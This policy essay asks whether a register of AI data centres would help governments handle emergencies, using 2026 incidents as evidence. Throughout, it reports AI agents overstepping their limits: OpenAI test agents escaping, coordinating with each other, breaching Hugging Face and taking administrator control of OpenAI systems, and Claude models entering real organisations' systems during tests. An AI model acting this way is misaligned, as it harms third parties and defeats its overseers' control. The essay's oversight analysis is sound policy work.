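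Accounts differ on some details. Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, according to Fortune (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report in which four people, including a Hugging Face co-founder, say the companies first communicated on 20 July. They may not have counted an enquiry that OpenAI made as a customer on 17 July.

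Information can reach leaders late inside a company, as it can inside a government, so it's hard to give one date on which OpenAI "knew". Some employees saw warning signs six weeks before the agents escaped on 8 July. But in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered.

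Law enforcement learned of the attack late and did not at first know its source. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion by 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack had ended three days earlier, and its source remained unknown until 20 July. Under a 15-day rule, counted from that date, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended. OpenAI made its own announcement two weeks before that deadline.

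### Anthropic's later discoveries

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own test records on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It disclosed a fourth on 9 September.

| Incidents | When they happened | Anthropic found them | Public disclosure |
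|---|---|---|---|
| First three | The earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth | January | August | 9 September |

Anthropic notified the first three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, the authorities might never have learned of these incidents. The oldest incident took the longest to find. Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff found it only while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

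An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Responsibility for a test can be divided much as it can for a data centre.

### Would a list of facilities have helped?

A list would probably not have prevented any of these incidents. Nobody needed one to find OpenAI, which was running its own tests in its own research environment. An emergency number for OpenAI might have helped in the week after the attack, because Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an internal OpenAI system. A call then would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have led OpenAI to stop its agents before 19 July.

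Information about the tests would have been more useful. If OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June within 24 hours, officials would have heard about it ten days before the agents escaped. Under a 15-day limit, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Even the faster report might not have changed anything, since OpenAI's staff had looked into the alert and decided that the test could continue. The takeover they found on 5 July was harder to dismiss. If OpenAI had reported it promptly, officials would have had a chance to question the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

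The Anthropic incidents would have been nearly impossible to detect from a facility's records, though a person reading the test logs would have had a much better chance. Each run involved one copy of a model working for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the first three incidents came from six runs out of 141,006. The runs' power use would have looked like that of ordinarily serving a model to users.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, itself reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It could observe the behaviour because it was running the test, whether or not it knew which building housed the chips.

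According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more such incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically, ideally with independent researchers investigating the worst. Good logs would have helped more than a facility register in all the cases above.

The register could have been essential if the July attack had gone slightly differently. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI's staff began removing them within hours. If the agents had locked the staff out, someone might have had to disconnect the machines from outside. Officials would then have needed to know which sites were involved, which companies ran them and whom to call.

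### The argument for knowing in advance

The case for collecting information about facilities before an emergency rests on four premises:

1. Some dangers require fast intervention from outside the company.
2. The intervention must reach particular machines.
3. An authority can't find out enough about those machines during the crisis.
4. Companies can't be relied on to supply the information in time.

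If all four hold, the authority has to have the information beforehand. The incidents support some of the premises better than others.

### Do some dangers need fast outside intervention?

Companies handled the 2026 incidents themselves. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems, and OpenAI shut down its own models. Governments would be too slow to prevent harms that take only an hour. That leaves governments a role in dealing with dangers that last from several hours to a few weeks and that the company responsible can't or won't stop.

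Some cases do fall within this range, though it is narrower than the argument's supporters sometimes suggest. OpenAI's agents had internet access for days before anyone stopped the attack, and OpenAI didn't halt all training and serving of the main model until 17 days after the agents escaped. A less cooperative company could have taken longer. The June dispute over Fable 5 also showed that a company and a government can disagree about whether a model is dangerous enough to withdraw.

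Future systems may leave companies less time to respond. In a letter that the prime minister read to MPs on 30 November, the AI Security Institute said there was evidence that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models was accelerating development. It said that how far this would go was "highly uncertain", according to the transcript published by Byrne. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. These findings are good reasons to prepare for outside intervention, but they don't show how often a government would need to step in.

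### Does a stop have to reach particular machines?

Preventing harm from an AI model often doesn't require finding the data centre that runs it. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without needing to know where they were running. Defenders can also protect the target of an attack, for example by changing stolen passwords or blocking the attacker's connection. Both approaches are usually quicker than tracking down a data centre.

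The second premise therefore applies mainly when the developer refuses, has lost control or is unknown. But even a willing developer can miss a version of a model it is trying to shut down. By 23 July OpenAI believed that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but six days later it found another version in use. OpenAI says this version had little traffic, so it may have caused no harm, though a more dangerous model could have done a lot in those six days.

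To find the forgotten version, OpenAI needed a complete inventory of its model versions and where each was running. A list of buildings wouldn't have revealed it. A facility register has to be linked to that inventory to be useful in these harder cases.

### Could officials find the machines during a crisis?

Governments could find out quite a lot about large sites. The UK government says that ten operators control two-thirds of the country's live data-centre capacity, so a small team of officials could quickly phone them all. The largest American sites are already public knowledge.

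The remaining third of British capacity, roughly 670 MW, is harder to oversee because it is divided among many smaller operators, and a single copy of a model may need only about 45 kW. An operator may also know only the cloud company that rents its hall. If the operator, the cloud company and a reseller each took four hours to answer in turn on a Sunday, officials would need 12 hours to identify one customer, and longer if the reseller was abroad and its office was closed.

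The July attack is some evidence of how slow this can be. Two companies with skilled investigators and good reason to cooperate took a week after the attack to discover that they were investigating the same event. They were trying to identify the attacker, which is a different problem from finding a known model's data centres, but officials might face both at once.

The third premise is therefore too strong about the location of large sites, but much more convincing about tenants, model versions and the people who can disconnect them.

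### Can companies supply the information in time?

The companies deserve some credit. No government forced OpenAI or Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, and Anthropic published its first three incidents within six days of finding them, even though the two victims it reached had noticed nothing.

But both companies learned of the incidents late, so they couldn't have reported them promptly. According to Fox Business, people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, making it hard for employees to monitor everything. Early explanations can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. In September, it said that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed, and that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless.

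Outsiders can also wait a long time for details. Three days after its announcement, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). The report was public by late August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described its contents. A careful report takes time and is worth waiting for, but it comes too late to help anyone manage the emergency.

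As late as September, the British MP Chi Onwurah was asking the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The House of Commons published her letter as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

The fourth premise holds for information about a fast-moving incident. The government would also depend on companies for much of a facility register, but they could supply those routine facts before an incident. OpenAI didn't know in early July what its agents were doing, but it presumably knew where it rented chips and whom to call there. An authority that wanted earlier warning of the danger itself would need incident reports, whistleblowers or its own testers.

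### A downloaded model on one server

The argument fails completely in some cases. Suppose a criminal downloads a model's published weights and runs the model on a single server with eight H100s to attack a hospital. The server has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for a model of roughly 600 billion parameters at one byte each. It draws about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. It is too small to be listed on even the strictest proposed register.

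An authority that knew everything about every large data centre in the world could still miss this machine. An order to the developer wouldn't help either. The hospital would have to rely on its own defences, on internet companies that could block the attack, and on the police.

Downloadable models are already capable enough for serious security work. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese one to help end the July attack. This is also a reason to be careful about restricting them, since defenders would lose a useful tool.

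An authority can stop a dangerous open-weight model only before its developer publishes the weights, even if the first harm happens months later. Before publication, the authority has to know what the model can do, which it can't learn from a list of data centres. Data centres would matter again if a criminal wanted to run thousands of copies, because that would require a large site or a great deal of rented computing.

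### The comparison with nuclear materials

Nuclear safeguards are an example of a register combined with a time limit for detecting violations. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declarations. One of the agency's goals is to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month. That time limit takes account of how long a country would need to turn the plutonium into a weapon.

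Belfield argues that AI, like nuclear energy, relies on large, visible infrastructure and specialised equipment. Belfield notes that the AI supply chain is even more concentrated, with only one to three companies at many steps, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each controlled good on the nuclear suppliers' list. Inspectors could count chips much as they account for nuclear material.

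Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so inspecting the file can't reveal the theft in the way that a careful inspection can reveal missing plutonium. Chips can also switch from serving a model to training one within hours, so inspecting a data centre reveals less about what it will be doing next week than inspecting a nuclear site does. Detection within a month would also be far too slow for an attack that takes days.

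Belfield also warns that the comparison would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training made huge sites less necessary. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models had modest training totals, which suggests that this may already be happening.
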